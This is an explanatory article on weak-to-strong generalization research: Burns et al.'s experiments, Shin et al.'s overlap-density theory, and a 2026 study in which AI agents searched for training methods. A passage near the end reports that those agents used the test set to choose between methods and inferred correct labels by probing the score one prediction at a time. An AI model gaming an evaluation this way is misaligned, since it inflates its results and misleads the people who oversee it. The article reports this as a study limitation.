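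The method relies on what the student learned in pretraining. If the student is wrong about a rare kind of example that the supervisor labels correctly, the same formula overrides the correct label.

The method also requires knowing how common each answer is. The language tasks had equal numbers of "yes" and "no", so the method counted the upper half of the student's probabilities in each batch as "yes". If only 2% of the correct answers were "yes", this rule would push many examples towards the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions in such cases, but a weak supervisor can get that share wrong, as the income classifier did when it predicted more than twice the true number of high earners. They also report poor results with related confidence losses on highly imbalanced data.

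### Errors the student can copy

The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used a language model to extract numerical features of science questions, then trained simple classifiers on those features. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every error, and it did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

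They then combined both kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors but kept the patterned ones.

In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 figure has a margin of error of 0.108, so it is not clearly above zero, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

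Standard remedies for label noise did not solve the problem. A loss designed to resist noisy labels did no better than cross-entropy. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

A more promising result resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' work on Waterbirds. A new last layer trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student's features and 78% on the features of the student fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right distinctions easier to find in the student's features, though a developer still needs correct labels to train the new last layer.

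### Examples that contain an easy and a hard pattern

These experiments compare training methods on fixed datasets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) instead studies which data allow a student to surpass its supervisor. They identify examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. They call the share of such examples the overlap density.

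Suppose that the supervisor judges product reviews by words of praise, while the student can also learn from descriptions of what happened:

| Review | Patterns | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent." | Easy only | Usually right |
| "Excellent. The battery lasted the whole trip." | Both | Usually right |
| "The battery lasted the whole trip." | Hard only | Close to a guess |

The second review's label is reliable because the review contains the word "excellent". From many such reviews, the student can learn that a long-lasting battery is good, and then classify the third review correctly. It couldn't learn this from the first review, which doesn't mention batteries, or from the third, whose label is too unreliable.

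The number of overlap examples therefore matters more for learning the hard pattern than the size of the dataset does. A source with 10,000 reviews and an overlap density of 5% has 500 overlap examples, while one with 2,000 reviews and a density of 40% has 800.

### The bound on the student's error

Shin and colleagues support this with a theorem that builds on a framework by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2024). Let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on hard-only examples, and D the share of those examples on which student and supervisor disagree. Let d be the share of disagreement on overlap examples that the supervisor labeled correctly. If the student gives similar examples the same label, its error rate on hard-only examples is at most

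$$\varepsilon_2+D-2c\,\varepsilon_2(1-d)$$

The number c describes how well correct labels spread from overlap examples to similar hard-only examples that the supervisor got wrong. Suppose ε₂ = 0.4, D = 0.35, d = 0.05 and c = 0.8. The student then corrects at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the supervisor's errors, or 30.4% of all hard-only examples, which leaves at most 9.6% uncorrected. The student also disagrees with the supervisor on up to 35% − 30.4% = 4.6% of hard-only examples where the supervisor was right. Its error rate on hard-only examples is therefore at most 14.2%, compared with the supervisor's 40%.

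The theorem explains how a student can improve but does not predict when it will, because nobody knows c for a real dataset and the formula does not include the overlap density. Support for the claim that more overlap examples help comes from the argument about useful examples and from experiments. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor mislabels at most half of the hard-only examples. Its condition on similar examples excludes much of the copying that Burns and colleagues observed, because a student that copied the supervisor's errors would often give similar examples different labels.

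### Detecting overlap and choosing sources

In real data, nobody has marked which patterns each example contains, so Shin and colleagues infer this in two steps. First they sort the examples by the supervisor's confidence, set a threshold where the scores change most clearly, and count the examples below it as hard-only. Then they score each remaining example by its similarity to the closest hard-only example, set a second threshold the same way, and count the examples above it as overlap.

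If each example is written as two numbers, the first for the easy pattern and the second for the hard pattern, a hard-only example is (0, 1), an easy-only example is (1, 0) and an overlap example is (1, 1). Multiplying an example's numbers by the matching numbers in the hard-only example and adding the results gives 0 for the easy-only example and 1 for the overlap example. Shin and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped data, mistakes in this comparison become rarer as the hard pattern gets stronger, and that the guarantee weakens with more noise or more dimensions. On real data, they compared the angles between vectors from a network's last layer.

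A developer who can buy unlabeled data from several sources can use the detector to choose among them. After trying each source once, the method repeatedly samples from the source with the highest value of

$$\text{detected overlap density}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

where T is the planned number of rounds and n is how often it has sampled the source. The second term favors sources that it has seldom tried. With two sources whose detected densities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and 25 rounds in total, the rule samples the better source 21 times.

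### What the experiments support

Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They also used nine datasets where the supervisor was a combination of simple labeling rules. For each dataset, they varied the share of detected overlap examples from 0% to 100%. The student generally improved as the share rose. It approached the ceiling on some datasets and only matched the supervisor on others. It did worse than the supervisor where overlap was scarce or detection was poor.

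Fewer wrong labels could also explain part of this. The non-overlap examples include the hard-only ones, on which the supervisor makes most of its errors, so raising the share of overlap examples also removes wrong labels. Comparing overlap densities at the same label error rate would separate the two effects.

Simulated data give clearer evidence because the researchers knew the patterns in them. Adding overlap examples, five at a time, to 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples improved the student mostly on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts. With few overlap examples, the student did worse than its supervisor on easy examples because it had learned from the wrong labels on hard-only examples.

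Choosing sources by detected overlap also beat random sampling on two language datasets, one of product reviews and one of dialogues. But Shin and colleagues had made the two sources by splitting each dataset with the same detector. The test therefore shows that the rule finds the source with more detected overlap, and that this can help the student. It does not show how well the detector would compare sources that differ in subject or style. Shin and colleagues also say that the method will not help on every dataset.

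### Where the supervisor is confidently wrong

The detector treats low confidence as a sign of a hard pattern, but a supervisor can have low confidence for other reasons. For example, it will probably have low confidence on a garbled review, which contains no pattern. If the detector counts that review as hard-only, it will count other reviews with similar garbled text as overlap. Since the score depends on the single most similar hard-only example, a few bad examples can cause errors.

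Confident errors are more serious. For example, the supervisor might confidently label the review "Great, it stopped working on the second day" as positive because it contains the word "great". Because the label is confident, the detector does not count the review as hard-only. If the review resembles others about breakdowns, the detector counts it as overlap and recommends it for training.

Suppose 100 reviews mention both a breakdown and the word "great", 70 of them are sarcastic, and the supervisor labels all 100 positive. Then 70% of the labels are wrong, and the student learns to associate breakdowns with positive reviews. More data from the same source would strengthen the mistake. Shin and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the supervisor makes few errors on overlap examples. A developer can check this assumption by having people read a sample of the supervisor's confident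 labels.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory. Its bounds on the student's error require a supervisor that is accurate on new data and whose confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

### Methods found by AI agents in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, and could plan experiments, train models and share results. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter student on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined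 work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, this cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, predicts the supervisor's error rates for each pair of answers from features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then combines the supervisor's label with the student's own estimate. Suppose the student gives answer A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.3/(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the chance rises to 34%.

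Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, is called overlap density but works differently from Shin and colleagues' detector. It keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own features. An example scores well if a simple classifier can predict its label from those features, if similar examples have the same label, if there are many similar examples, and if the supervisor is fairly but not completely sure of the label. This should remove many random errors, but it could keep systematic errors, because similar examples share the wrong label, and it could discard a correctly labeled example that few others resemble.

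The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates what the best method would achieve on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use the test set to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on mathematics and programming tasks that the agents had not used in their search. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

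Wen and colleagues also tried the method that estimates error rates on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the model to reason before choosing would have drawn out more of its knowledge, but they did not test this.

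### How closely these experiments resemble human supervision

Burns and colleagues raise two main objections to their own set-up. One is that future models may be much better at copying people than large models are at copying small ones. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. But language models train on vast amounts of human writing, so a more capable model may predict human mistakes very well. In the test where the question included the supervisor's answer, PGR was near zero, which shows how much this could matter.

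The other objection is that the students may have learned the answers in pretraining, because text on the web contains many questions like those in the language tasks, with good human answers. Fine-tuning may only have drawn out what the students had already learned, and knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to draw out. The ImageNet experiment partly answers this objection, because its students were pretrained without class labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But people can recognize the objects in those photographs, so the experiment does not test knowledge beyond human ability.

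Correct labels on easy cases may not be enough either. In a related chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on the average puzzle, but did no better on the hardest ones than models that weren't fine-tuned.

Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which developers would lack for the tasks that motivate this research. Without those answers, they could not calculate the ceiling or identify the best point to stop training. The experiments also do not show what happens when a model trains to maximize the student's scores, which could expose weaknesses like those of the automatic checkers. Burns and colleagues present their methods as evidence that progress is possible, but do not recommend using them. They suggest a more realistic test in which children of about eight or nine label data for the strongest models, so that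 the errors would at least be human.
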